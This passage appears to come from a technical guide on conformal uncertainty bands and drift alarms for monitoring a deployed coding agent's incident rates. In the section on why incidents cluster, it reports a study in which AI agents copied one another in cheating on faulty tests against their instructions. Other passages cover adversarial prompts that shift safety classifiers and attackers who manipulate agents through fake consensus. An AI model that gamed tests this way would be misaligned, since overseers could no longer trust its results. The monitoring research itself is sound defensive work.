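| Yes | Yes | Inputs too different from the old ones for reweighting to work |
| No | Yes | A change in how outcomes depend on inputs |

The coding agent's update belongs in the last row, because customers ask for the same things as before but the agent handles them worse. Retraining a forecast on a new mix of customers would not correct for this, but labels from the new model would.

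Prinster and colleagues compared WATCH with the alarm by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which tracks the miss rate directly. Each method was allowed at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. On three datasets, WATCH took an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations to detect a harmful change, and the other alarm took 537, 603 and 803. WATCH's advantage mostly disappeared under a weaker guarantee that allowed one false alarm per 20,000 observations on average. WATCH needed 102, 156 and 143 observations, and the fastest version of the other alarm needed 111, 154 and 193. On these datasets, the choice of guarantee therefore affected speed more than the choice of method.

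Dubey and Huo tested the opposite weakness, unnecessary alarms, by changing the scores in three ways that didn't alter any hit or miss. An ordinary conformal test martingale raised an alarm in 14%, 96% and 97% of runs, while their own alarm, which counts misses, went off in 0.3%. The scores had changed, so the martingale's alarms were correct, but a company that reset its bands after each one would have discarded good data.

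### Detecting shifts in safety classifiers without labels

An alarm based on misses needs labels, and labels for safety monitors are often late or missing. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (June 2026), Leong tested what a company can detect from a classifier's scores alone. Leong's alarm measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the most recent 100 or 200 scores and a fixed set of earlier ones. Leong ran it 800 times across four classifiers and five types of shift, such as rephrased harmful prompts and prompts with adversarial suffixes.

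In 86.8% of runs, the alarm went off after the shift and stayed quiet on a matching stream with no shift. The average delay was 39.7 prompts with the 100-score window. Every other run failed because of a false alarm, either before the shift or on the unshifted stream. The false alarm rate was between 2% and 9.5%, depending on the classifier.

The test conditions were favorable because the prompts before the shift were harmless and those after it were mostly harmful, so the scores would be expected to change even if the classifier's accuracy stayed the same. Real harmless traffic is also more varied than the test data. When Leong mixed in coding, creative writing and other conversations, the false alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, so a company has to set the threshold using traffic like its own.

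Changes that affect only some prompts are harder to detect. In a simulation, this alarm detected at least 80% of such changes only when they affected 20% or more of the prompts. CUSUM, a classical method that adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate when only 4% of prompts changed, but took about 930 prompts to do so. An alarm's speed in detecting a complete change is therefore a poor guide to how well it will detect a partial one.

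### When reweighting old data fails

Reweighting after an alarm needs no new labels, but it does require an estimate of how much more common each kind of input has become. Leong estimated this by training a simple classifier to tell old prompts from new ones using the safety classifiers' internal representations. These have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the simple classifier could often separate the two groups perfectly. When it did, every old case got the same weight, the lowest permitted, so the reweighting had no effect.

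This happened for three of the four safety classifiers. The system kept producing sets of labels as usual, so the output didn't reveal the problem. On a collection of real jailbreak prompts, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard had 55.5% coverage against a 90% target. Reducing the representation to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights raised coverage to 88.5%. Leong measured this repair on only one type of shift, so it is less certain for others. A company that reweights can at least check whether all its weights are nearly equal right after an alarm, which suggests that the estimate has failed.

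Reweighting can also fail for a more basic reason. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated sets of answers to multiple-choice questions on language models working alone, with a target of 90% coverage. Coverage fell to 74% when the models first read an invented conversation in which several other agents all gave the same wrong answer. It rose to about 94% when the other agents were all correct.

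Reweighting by question has no effect because the questions were the same in every condition, so each has a weight of 1. An alarm based only on the questions would not go off either. Including the conversation in the input doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can choose a new conversation after seeing how the company responds.

The average also hides the worst damage. Among the least confident answers that the original sets still covered, coverage fell from 87% to 47%. An attacker could find such cases without knowing the right answers. Choosing the 10% of questions on which the system reported the least confidence could cut coverage on them from 92% to 52%, while overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%. A company that reports a single coverage figure could easily mistake the four-point drop for noise, so it should check low-confidence cases separately.

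Calibrating on answers given under the same pressure restored coverage to 90% overall and to 84% among the low-confidence cases. The average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. A system that acts by itself only when one option remains would then act on 3.6% of questions, down from 44.6% before the attack. The company also needs to know in advance what kind of pressure to calibrate for. I think the main lesson is for ordinary deployments. If an agent will read other agents' messages, the company should collect its calibration labels from an agent that reads them too.

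### What to do with the old labels

After an alarm or before a planned release, the coding company can widen its band by judgment, discard the calm data, let them fade out, or collect fresh labels before customers use the new model. For the update on day 61, the results would be:

| Response | Band after the update | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Widen by judgment, assuming the rate at most triples | "0 to 9" from the first day | Covers only 72% of days at the new rate |
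| Discard the calm data on day 61 | Unlimited for nine days, then typically "0 to 12" | No usable band for nine days |
| Keep the last 60 days of data | Rises to "0 to 6" within about five days, then slowly further | Guaranteed average coverage is only 45% after 10 days, 71% after 20 and 81% after 30 |
| Label nine batches of 200 test sessions before release | Typically "0 to 12" from the first day | 1,800 extra labels |

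Widening the band by judgment is the only response that needs no data from the new model. It depends entirely on a guess about how bad an update can be, but even a guess that is too low is much better than leaving the band at "0 to 4". The company can use it for the first nine days and then switch to a calibrated band.

The 60-day window responds too slowly because the top of a 90% band depends on the sixth-highest count in the window. That count comes from the new model only after six days, when it is the lowest of the new model's six counts. Exponential discounting has a similar lag. Both rules also give weight to the bad month's counts for too long. After the rate returns to 1% on day 91, the 60-day window keeps the band too wide for about eight weeks.

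A fresh calibration set is small, so its band may cover fewer days than intended. With nine days or batches, the top of the band is the highest of nine counts. The band covers at least 90% of days on average, but in about one case in six the highest count is 10 or lower, and the band then covers at most 82% of days. The company should therefore keep adding new labels after the band becomes finite. Test sessions help only if they resemble real ones, and a batch of easy test tasks would make the band too narrow.

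If the company doesn't know when conditions changed, it has to decide which data to discard. Liang and colleagues' method combines a test for drift with automatic updates of the calibration set, and it doesn't need the dates of the changes. They prove that, for independent data, no method can do much better in the worst case, whether the changes are abrupt or gradual.

Replacing the calibration set leaves ACI's long-run guarantee intact, since the proof holds wherever the bands come from. It is better to leave the working miss rate α_t running, because resetting it to its starting value weakens the guarantee. With γ = 0.05, each start, including the first, allows about three misses above the target. Six resets in a year would therefore allow about 21, and coverage could be as low as 84%.

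While the new calibration set is too small for a finite band, every day counts as a hit, so α_t rises and the first finite bands will be too narrow. The company can avoid this by not updating α_t on those days. The guarantee then covers only the days with enough data for a finite band, which are the days that matter to a reader.

### Recalibrating at every upgrade

Model upgrades are a routine case because the company knows the date in advance. Dubey and Huo replaced a language model with 1.5 billion parameters with a smaller one with 0.5 billion, aiming for a miss rate of 10%. The miss rate averaged 9.9% when they recalibrated the threshold on the new model, but was 16.4% when they used a threshold calibrated on the old model's scores.

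An old threshold can also be too loose after a model change. In a single run that replaced the smaller model with the larger one, keeping the old threshold gave a miss rate of 5.4%, compared with 7.5% after fresh calibration. The lower miss rate came from sets that were wider than they needed to be, and nobody has checked whether the next upgrade would err in the same direction.

Fresh calibration works only if the company chooses the new version before it collects the labels. If it tries many versions on the same labels and keeps the one with the tightest threshold, it will tend to pick one that did well on those labels by chance. In a simulation with 100 equally good candidates and a 10% target, the chosen version's true miss rate was 15.9%. When new labels were collected after the choice, it was 9.9%.

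The average miss rate may be 10%, but the rate can be higher with a particular calibration set, so Dubey and Huo also compute an upper limit on each version's miss rate. With 100 labels and a 1.25% chance that the limit is wrong, the limit is 17.5%. Each upgrade adds another chance of a wrong limit. If a company allowed a 5% chance at each of 100 upgrades, and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one limit was wrong would be 99.4%.

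The remedy is to share one 5% budget among all the upgrades, just as the simplest confidence sequence shares it among looks. A company that knows it will make 100 can give each a share of 0.05%. If it doesn't know the number, it can give upgrade number r a share of

5% × 6/(π²r²)

The share is 3.0% for the first upgrade, 0.76% for the second and 0.03% for the tenth, and the shares never add up to more than 5%. Attempts that the company calibrates and then abandons also use up their share, because otherwise it could keep trying until it got a limit it liked. Later upgrades have smaller shares and therefore looser limits, but the difference is modest when there are plenty of labels. With 1,000 labels per upgrade, the limit rose from 12.1% to 15.0% over 100 upgrades.

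An alarm then watches for misses above these limits. Dubey and Huo use a betting alarm whose accumulated wealth, unlike the calibration set, carries over from one version to the next. This is valid because each bet concerns only the limit of the version in use, so evidence against an old version doesn't bias the estimate for a new one. Keeping the wealth matters a great deal when upgrades are frequent. In a simulation with an upgrade every 100 questions and a miss rate 4 percentage points above the limit, the alarm that kept its wealth detected the problem in 99.9% of runs. Two alarms that restarted at each upgrade, with a share of the error budget each time, detected it in 0.6% and 4.5% of runs. A company that resets its alarm at every release may never collect enough evidence to notice that all its releases are slightly worse than promised.

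On real model scores with a total error budget of 5%, the alarm went off in all 210 runs with a harmful shift and in none of the 222 with a harmless shift or no shift. Many of these runs shared the same questions and calibration labels, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent runs would be. When Dubey and Huo drew fresh questions and labels for each run, the detection rate was low when the miss rate was just above the limit and close to 100% when it was more than four percentage points above.

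### False resets and late resets

Resetting after every release discards old data that is often still useful, because many releases change very little. Li studied changes known in advance. When Australia's electricity market moved to five-minute settlement in October 2021, a 90% interval set on earlier data covered only 51.5% of the next 400 days. But of the nine real changes Li examined, this was the only one large enough for the data to show a benefit from restarting ACI on the announced date.

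Simulations show the trade more exactly. Li measured how far the next interval's true coverage was from 90%, on average, at the 50th forecast after the announced date:

| What happened on the date | Discard all earlier errors | Best adaptive method without the date | Ordinary ACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very large shift | 3.5 points | 5.2 points | 8.1 points |
| Nothing | 3.6 points | 1.7 points or less | Not given here |

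The second row compares against DtACI, which runs several step sizes at once. A needless reset roughly doubles the error, because the new threshold comes from only 49 outcomes. Frequent resets are worse. When Li discarded all earlier errors at each of 38 US interest-rate decisions, coverage ten days later was 12.8 points from the target on average, compared with 6.8 for DtACI.

Whether a reset is worthwhile depends on the size of the change. In Li's simulations, restarting ACI did not help when the 90% threshold moved by up to about one standard deviation of the old scores, but it clearly helped when the threshold moved by about two or more. The coding agent's update moves the threshold from 4 to 12 incidents, which is almost six standard deviations, so a reset is worthwhile. A rise in the incident rate from 1% to 1.3% would move the threshold by less than one standard deviation. The band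 "0 to 4" would still cover about 88% of days, and the company would do better to keep its data.

Before a release, the company doesn't know which kind of change to expect. It can discard the old data on the release date and go without a band for nine days, or keep "0 to 4" until three misses in a row set off the alarm. If the update is as bad as the one on day 61, waiting leads to about 3.3 misses. The company then discards everything from before the release, but it already has several days of new labels, so it goes without a band for only about five more days. If the update is harmless, waiting has almost no downside.

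If one release in four is that bad, resetting at every release is better than waiting for the alarm only when a miss harms the company more than about nine times as much as a day without a band. If half of all releases are that bad, the threshold falls to about four times. A company that uses the band to plan reviewers' shifts would probably wait for the alarm, while one that uses it to decide whether the agent may keep running would probably reset. Labelling 1,800 test sessions before each release avoids the choice but takes nine days of reviewers' work.

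## Handling bursts of incidents

On day 120 of the coding example, reviewers find 22 incidents among their 200 sessions. About two are the usual background, and the other 20 come from one customer's script, which keeps misfiring until day 122. The count alone would also fit a lasting rise in the incident rate to 11%. A burst and a lasting shift can look identical on the first day because the difference only shows later, when the burst ends with its cause or the shift continues until someone fixes the agent.

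The company should stop using its old labels after a shift, because they are misleading, but keep them after a burst, because they are still the best guide to an ordinary day. Suppose the company relies on the alarm that requires three misses in a row, which goes off on day 122, just as the burst ends. If the company then discards everything from before day 120, it has no finite band until day 129. From then until day 158 the band is "0 to 22", because the three burst counts make up so much of the new calibration set. The false reset therefore leaves the company without useful bands for 36 days.

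### Telling a burst from a shift

Waiting shows whether the company is seeing a burst or a lasting shift. If it keeps "0 to 4" as a fixed reference, the burst causes three or four misses in two weeks, while a shift to a 4% rate causes about 13. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed threshold this way for industrial control systems, and treats a gradual rise in the number of times its score exceeds the threshold as a sign of drift. The score measures only how much the anomaly level has jumped since the previous reading. In the coding example, such a score would react to the first day of the update and the first day of the burst alike.

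Looking at causes is faster. On day 120, 20 of the 22 incidents come from one customer, whereas a worse model would produce incidents across many customers. Reviewers can check this on the first day if they record the customer, the script and the model version with each label. The check is less reliable when a burst comes from something many customers share, such as a broken software library.

Sometimes even years of data don't show whether a burst of incidents is temporary or a lasting change. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) use epidemiologists' distinction between a stable background and episodic surges. They found that incidents with autonomous vehicles rose and fell repeatedly, while deepfake incidents moved to a new level and stayed there. They used a different statistical model for each pattern, but concluded that the models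 alone were inadequate and that experts should make the final judgment. The vehicle data covered 128 months but only 75 incidents, and 57% of the months had none.

### Effective sample size

Clustering also makes the estimated incident rate less precise. By day 60, reviewers have found about 120 incidents in 12,000 sessions. If the incidents are independent, the standard error of the rate is 0.09 percentage points. Suppose instead that they form 6 clusters of 20, each with a single cause. The number of clusters varies by about its square root, which is 2.45 clusters or 49 incidents, so the standard error is 49/12,000, or 0.41 points. The 12,000 sessions then give only about as much precision as 600 independent ones.

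With so few causes, the usual symmetric interval is also a poor approximation. An exact 95% interval for six independent events runs from 2.2 to 13.1, which gives an incident rate between 0.37% and 2.2%, compared with 0.82% to 1.18% for the ordinary interval that treats the incidents as independent.

Real clusters are rarely all-or-nothing. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) uses a standard formula from survey statistics, the design effect:

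design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

Here B is the number of cases in a cluster, and ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters. The design effect multiplies the variance, so its square root multiplies the width of the bound. If the company's sessions came in groups of 20, the results would be:

| ρ | Design effect | Effective number of sessions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
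| 0 | 1 | 12,000 | 0.09 points |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 6,150 | 0.13 points |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 1,140 | 0.29 points |
| 1 | 20 | 600 | 0.41 points |

Even a correlation of 0.05 widens the bound by 40%. A company that knows which sessions belong together can use clustered standard errors instead of estimating the correlation ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends them for tests with groups of related questions. Clustered standard errors treat a perfectly correlated cluster as one observation, and equal the ordinary standard error when there is no correlation.

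The rule of three assumes independent cases, so clustering weakens clean results too. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies similar arithmetic to test prompts, where 299 independent clean answers rule out a 1% harm rate with 95% confidence. But if 300 prompts came from 15 templates, and all prompts from the same template gave the same result, a model with a 1% harm rate would pass 86% of the time.

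### What happened today and what comes next

The daily audit still works when incidents cluster, because reviewers draw 200 sessions at random from the day's 10,000 and each session has the same chance of selection whether or not it belongs to a cluster. On day 120 they found 22 incidents, so the ordinary formula gives a 95% interval of about 7% to 15% for the share of that day's sessions that went wrong. The formula would fail if reviewers saved time by picking ten customers and labelling 20 sessions from each, because one unlucky choice of customer could then skew the estimate.

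If the first sixty days contained six clusters, 1.0% ± 0.18 points is still a good interval for the incident rate during those sixty days. The standard error of 0.41 points applies to how often the process produces incidents in general, which is what someone planning for the next sixty days needs to know. At a known rate of 1%, reviewers should expect, with about 95% probability, between 99 and 141 incidents in that period if incidents are independent, and between 40 and 220 if they come in clusters of 20.

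Tomorrow's forecast changes even more. If six clusters arrive at random over sixty days and each lasts a day, about 90% of days have no incidents. A 90% band containing only zero would then meet its target, and it would be off by at least 20 incidents whenever it missed. The average rate is still 1%, but the band "0 to 4" would cover no more days than a band of zero.

### Why AI incidents cluster

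Copies of one model tend to fail in the same way on the same input. A prompt template, a customer's script or a faulty tool can therefore turn one weakness into hundreds of incidents, and a model update can expose every customer to it at once. Attackers add to these bursts by reusing attacks that work. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) cites empirical support for modelling cyberattacks as events that make further attacks more likely.

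Agents can also copy each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, built 12 networks of 256 AI agents that worked on programming problems. One test in each problem was faulty, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. Every agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

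Vaid did not assign most of those neighbours to cheat, so the comparison could partly reflect other things neighbours had in common. The study's controlled experiments are stronger evidence for imitation. In one, Vaid varied how many cheats a shared record showed as accepted by the system. Raising that number from zero to one increased the share of agents who cheated from 44% to 96% for one model and from 9% to 86% for another. Cheating spread even when it was caught. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one still cheated.

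The networks also show that a large sample can be misleading. On one programming problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, while on the other, no agent cheated in any of 3,055 submissions. The networks produced 9,167 submissions in total, but for predicting how much agents would cheat on a third problem, these are closer to two observations.

A burst of imitated cheating may end when the conversation ends. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. These were all programming tasks, and most of the agents used one model. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.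 A model update could therefore change how much incidents cluster as well as how often they occur.

### The burst under ACI

Suppose ACI's working miss rate α_t is 0.10 on day 120, the step size γ is 0.05, and the company uses a large, fixed calibration set from the calm period. With typical counts, the next month looks like this:

| Day | α_t | Level | Band | Incidents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
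| 120 | 0.100 | 90% | 0 to 4 | 22 | Miss |
| 121 | 0.055 | 94.5% | 0 to 4 | 22 | Miss |
| 122 | 0.010 | 99% | 0 to 6 | 22 | Miss |
| 123 | −0.035 | Above 100% | Unlimited | 2 | Hit |
| 131 | 0.005 | 99.5% | 0 to 6 | 2 | Hit |
| 150 | 0.100 | 90% | 0 to 4 | 2 | Hit |

After the burst, α_t needs seven hits to reach zero, so the band stays unlimited for about a week. Because one miss lowers α_t as much as nine hits raise it, α_t needs 27 hits to return to 0.10. The chance of getting there without another miss is only about 55%, even though the agent is back to normal.

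The band widens too late. It misses on all three burst days and is then unlimited on days with two incidents. With γ = 0.005, α_t would fall only to 0.0865 and the band would stay at "0 to 4" throughout. It would still miss on the same three days, but the company would have a usable band the following week. A small step is therefore better for a burst this short, although it was much worse in the month after the model update.

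### Burst counts in the calibration set

A rolling calibration set keeps the burst for much longer. Suppose the company uses the last sixty days, of which 57 were calm and three had 22 incidents each. The effect depends on the target level:

| Target | Count that sets the top of the band | Sixty calm days | With three burst days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Sixth highest | Usually 0 to 4 | Usually 0 to 4 or 0 to 5 |
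| 95% | Third highest | Usually 0 to 4 or 0 to 5 | 0 to 22 |
| 99%, plain quantile | Highest | Usually 0 to 5, 6 or 7 | 0 to 22 |

The 90% band hardly changes, because three days are too few to reach the sixth-highest count. A six-day burst would reach it. The 95% band jumps to "0 to 22" and stays there until the first burst day leaves the window. A 99% band stays at 22 until all three have left. (Strictly, split conformal prediction needs at least 99 days for a finite 99% band, so the last row applies to a dashboard that skips the correction for the unseen day.)

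ACI makes this worse, because it uses the highest counts whenever α_t is low. With this window and γ = 0.05, the band would be unlimited on days 122 and 123 and then "0 to 22" for ten days. El Halabi and Brandt saw the same kind of lag in simulations where forecast errors temporarily became more spread out. The bands stayed too wide after the errors returned to normal, and covered more outcomes than intended while they narrowed.

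### Counting causes

One remedy is to count causes instead of incidents, so the 60 incidents from days 120 to 122 become one event in the record. The ordinary formulas then work again, provided the causes are independent.

The company needs a rule for deciding what counts as one cause. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which combines records from several public databases of AI incidents, treats one harmful event or one continuous episode as a single incident. When in doubt, it keeps records separate, because merging them wrongly would erase an incident, while failing to merge them leaves a duplicate. This is sensible for a safety record, but duplicates make an uncertainty bound too narrow.

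These choices change the totals a lot. *RiskNet* (2026) grouped 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents, an average of 4.87 each. About 30% of incidents had a single report, and a few had very many. A bound that treated the reports as independent would be at least 2.2 times too narrow. Time limits on grouping can also split an incident. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the OECD's monitor groups news within a four-day processing window, so later articles about an incident can create new entries.

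Counting causes also leaves out how many incidents each one produced. A script that misfires a thousand times counts the same as a script that misfires once, but it needs far more reviewers. The company should therefore also record the number of incidents per cause.

### Count models that allow for clustering

If the company can't identify causes, it can use a model that allows more variation than independent incidents would produce. The negative binomial distribution does this with one extra parameter. The UK Health Security Agency used it to set daily alert thresholds for Covid-19 in 316 local areas, as Simms, Charlett and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system*.

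The negative binomial fits the coding example badly. The sixty days, three of them burst days, have a mean of 3 incidents per day and a variance of about 21. A negative binomial with those values gives a 90% band of 0 to 9, which is about twice as wide as necessary for an ordinary day, yet its upper end is still far below the burst-day count of 22. The model works better when clusters are frequent and vary in size, leaving no clear gap between ordinary days and burst days.

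A self-exciting model, or Hawkes process, describes the spread itself. In the form that *The Ancestor Hawkes Process with an Application to Group Chat Data* (2026) sets out, the current rate is

background rate + the sum of a boost from each past incident, which fades with time

If each incident triggers K others on average, with K below 1, an initial incident produces a cluster that averages 1/(1 − K) incidents, including the first. Over long periods, the bound on the rate has to be wider by the same factor. With K = 0.5, the average cluster has two incidents and the bound is twice as wide.

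Such models need plenty of data at the right time scale. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) fitted one to alerts from a network intrusion detector. The self-exciting effect was strongest when alerts were grouped into one- or two-minute periods and weakened quickly over longer ones. In the full dataset, the pattern looked more like a smoothly changing rate. *A new method for augmenting short time series* (2026), a study of pain crises in sickle cell disease, examines how many events are needed to tell a self-exciting process from a steady one. The coding company had only one burst in 122 days, so it could not estimate K with any confidence.

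### Giving burst days less weight

The Covid-19 system also protected its baseline from past outbreaks. It left out the latest 14 days, so a new outbreak couldn't immediately raise the threshold for detecting it. Older days with large standardized errors stayed in the baseline but counted less. A day with a standardized error of 5, for example, got 1/25 of its usual weight.

As with discounting, lower weights leave less data to support a high target level. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that learns its weights from recent errors. It adapts quickly once an anomalous stretch begins, which reduces the number of alarms. But this is risky for a company watching for incidents, because the alarms could stop while the burst continues.

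### Separate bounds for background and bursts

The company could instead publish two forecasts. On an ordinary day, the band is "0 to 4", with a separate estimate of how often bursts start. While the company knows the script is running, the band is about "15 to 29". Once someone has stopped the script, the company can return to "0 to 4" without waiting for 27 hits.

The estimate of how often bursts start is the weak part, because it is based on only one burst in 122 days. The 90% interval runs from one burst every 26 days to one every six and a half years. The dashboard should show that range, since the band for ordinary days would otherwise look like a forecast for all days.

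If the company doesn't know the cause, it can widen the bounds quickly and narrow them slowly. The Covid-19 system rated an area red if cases exceeded the threshold on at least two of the last 14 days. Under that rule, the coding agent would turn red on day 121 and stay red until day 134. The rule avoids declaring a burst over after one quiet day, but it leaves the warning up for 12 days after the script has stopped. Simms and colleagues could not measure how well the system detected real outbreaks, because nobody knew exactly when those had occurred. The best waiting period for an AI monitor depends on how long the bursts it tracks usually last and how often they return after a pause.

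### Deleting bursts as outliers

Deleting the burst days before calibrating lowers a band's coverage below its nominal level, and the days it misses include all of the worst ones. Suppose a three-day burst occurs every sixty days, so that 5% of days are burst days. A 90% band calibrated on the other 95% covers 90% of those days and none of the burst days, which is 85.5% of all days.

Deleting days because their counts are high makes the top of the band too low even if there has never been a burst, because the highest counts in a calm period are ordinary chance variation and determine where the top should be. Wang (2026), in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, shows that trimming suspicious cases replaces the calibration set with a different population rather than purifying it. Trimming helps when the filter removes mostly contaminated cases and, among clean cases, is unrelated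 to the size of the forecast error.

In one of Wang's simulations, contaminated cases, which had unusual inputs and small errors, lowered coverage to 87.1% against a 90% target. Filtering on the inputs raised coverage to 89.5%, close to the 89.8% that clean data gave. When only the outcomes were corrupted, the bands became so wide that they covered 99.98% of cases, and a filter on the inputs couldn't detect the corruption. In a test with US census data, three common filters removed clean and contaminated cases at nearly the same rate, and coverage changed by at most 0.05 percentage points.

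The coding company should therefore choose which sessions to remove by their cause, never by the day's count. It can remove the script's sessions from the calibration set for the background band if it can identify them and labels the band as excluding bursts. When it reports how often the band held across all days, it should still count days 120 to 122 as misses.

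## Testing a method and displaying its bounds

By day 122, the coding company has several candidate methods for its forecast band and four months of labelled outcomes to compare them on. It should replay the data in time order, computing each day's band from only the labels that had arrived by then and checking it against that day's count. Shuffling the days would spread the bad month evenly through the record and hide how slowly a method adapts. The company should also choose settings such as the step size on one stretch of data and judge them on a later one, because any setting will look good on the data used to choose it.

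### What to measure in a replay

| Measure | How to compute it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Overall coverage | Share of all days on which the band held | An average far from the target |
| Local coverage | The same share over a recent stretch or one group of cases | Failures that good months offset |
| Width | Average and largest size of the finite bands | Bands that hold only because they are wide |
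| Unlimited or empty bands | Share of days with either | Days without a usable forecast |
| Longest run of misses | Most misses in a row | Slow adaptation, or bursts |
| Recovery time | Days from a change until coverage is back at the target | Speed of adaptation |

Jun and Ohn judge coverage first and compare widths mainly among methods whose coverage is close to the target. They also treat too much coverage with very wide bands as a sign that the data window is too long and contains outdated cases, and unstable coverage or erratic widths as a sign that it is too short.

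Some runs of misses occur by luck, so they need a benchmark. If a band has an independent 10% chance of missing each day, the chance of at least one run of three misses in a year is about 28%, and the chance of at least one run of four is about 3%.

### The interval score

The interval score, which El Halabi and Brandt use to compare step sizes, charges for both width and misses:

score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside the band

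Lower scores are better. The factor 2/α suits a band that can miss at either end, with half the permitted misses at each end. The coding company's bands start at zero and can miss only at the top, so its factor should be 1/α, which is 10 at a 90% target. On a day with 3 incidents, the band "0 to 4" scores 4 and "0 to 12" scores 12. On a day with 8 incidents, "0 to 4" scores 4 + 10 × 4 = 44, and "0 to 12" still scores 12.

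On calm days, "0 to 4" has the best (lowest) average score, 4.7, compared with 5.2 for both "0 to 3" and "0 to 5". With a factor of 20, "0 to 5" would narrowly have the best score, because the scoring would then favor a band that covers 95% of days.

Penalizing width matters when scoring uncertainty bounds. Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, tested a score for banks' loss forecasts that penalized the number and size of misses but not caution. In simulations, the score ranked six of seven flawed models below the true one more often than a simple count of misses did. It never ranked the seventh below the true one, probably because that model's forecasts were too cautious.

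An average score can also show why a band does badly. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, split it into three parts:

average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the score of the best band that never changes. To find the other two parts, replace each band that the method issued with the band that would have scored best on the days when it was issued. Discrimination is how much better these replacements score than the best constant band, and miscalibration is how much worse the method's own bands score than the replacements. For days 1 to 90 of the coding example, the expected values are:

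| Band on calm days, then after the update | Average score | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4, then 0 to 4 | 18.01 | 11.29 | 0 | 6.72 |
| 0 to 9, then 0 to 9 | 11.29 | 11.29 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 4, then 0 to 9 | 8.44 | 11.29 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| 0 to 4, then 0 to 12 | 7.55 | 11.29 | 3.74 | 0 |

The constant band "0 to 9" holds on 91% of the ninety days and has no miscalibration, yet it holds on only 72% of days in the bad month. Its zero discrimination reveals this weakness. Allen and colleagues consider overall coverage a weak check because it can miss failures like this. The usual remedy is to group the bands by period, region or width and check each group's coverage.

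Unlimited bands have an infinite score, so *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) averages the score over finite bands and reports the share of unlimited bands separately. The company needs both numbers, because a method could improve its average over finite bands by issuing unlimited bands on difficult days.

### Adding artificial shifts and bursts

The company's record contains only one lasting change and one burst, too few to compare methods. It can simulate more by drawing calm days at random and adding incidents. Some runs should raise the rate to 1.3%, 2% or 4% from a random date, and others should add 20 incidents a day for one, three or six days. Runs with no change show how often a method resets or widens its bounds unnecessarily. The company should also delay the labels in each run by as long as its reviewers usually take.

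Repeated runs show recovery much more clearly than a single history does. With 900 runs, the company can estimate coverage on the fifth day after a change to within about one percentage point, using the share of runs in which the band held that day. With a single history, it has to average over many days, so old misses still affect the estimate after the band has recovered. Suppose a band misses on nine of the first ten days after a change and then returns to exactly 90% coverage. Its coverage over the latest 100 days would stay near 82% for about three months after the band recovered, until the early misses left the window.

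Some of the artificial changes should leave the inputs unchanged. Solozobov injected changes into a set of about 590,000 payment transactions and withheld the fraud labels for 30 to 180 days. Signals that need no labels detected every change that affected the transactions' features, but none that affected only which transactions were fraudulent.

Changes can also make a threshold invalid while the model still looks competent. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) tested this on network traffic from a dataset other than the one used for calibration. Two language models still ranked the correct label first 77% to 78% of the time, but their prediction sets never contained it because the models' confidence no longer reached the old threshold. The average set size and the share of empty sets are useful early warnings because a company can track them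 without labels.

### Reading local coverage without false alarm

Suppose the band held on 84 of the last 100 days, against a 90% target. If the days are independent, the standard deviation of this share is √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3 percentage points. A correct band would hold on 84 or fewer days in about 4% of 100-day periods.

That is weak evidence if people check often. Someone who checks the latest 100 days every morning for another 100 days has about an 18% chance of seeing 84% or less at least once, even though the band is correct. Over a year of deployment, the chance is roughly a third. Clustered misses widen the range further: if misses always came in threes, the standard deviation would be about 5 points.

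Bank regulators face the same problem. A bank's risk model gives a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days, and regulators count the days out of 250 when it does. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* shows that no single cut-off works well. If regulators rejected models with five or more such days, they would reject 10.8% of accurate models and accept 43.9% of models whose stated loss the bank exceeds on 2% of days. With a cut-off of seven, they would reject only 1.4% of the accurate models but accept 76.4% of the inaccurate ones.

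The committee therefore uses three zones. Green needs no action, amber calls for more information, and red means that the model is almost certainly wrong. Amber starts at the number of misses where an accurate model has at least a 95% chance of that many or fewer, and red starts where the chance reaches 99.99%. For a 90% band over 100 independent days, the same rule gives:

| True coverage | Green: 0 to 14 misses | Amber: 15 to 22 | Red: 23 or more |
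|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92.7% | 7.3% | 0.01% |
| 85% | 46% | 52% | 2% |
| 80% | 8% | 66% | 26% |

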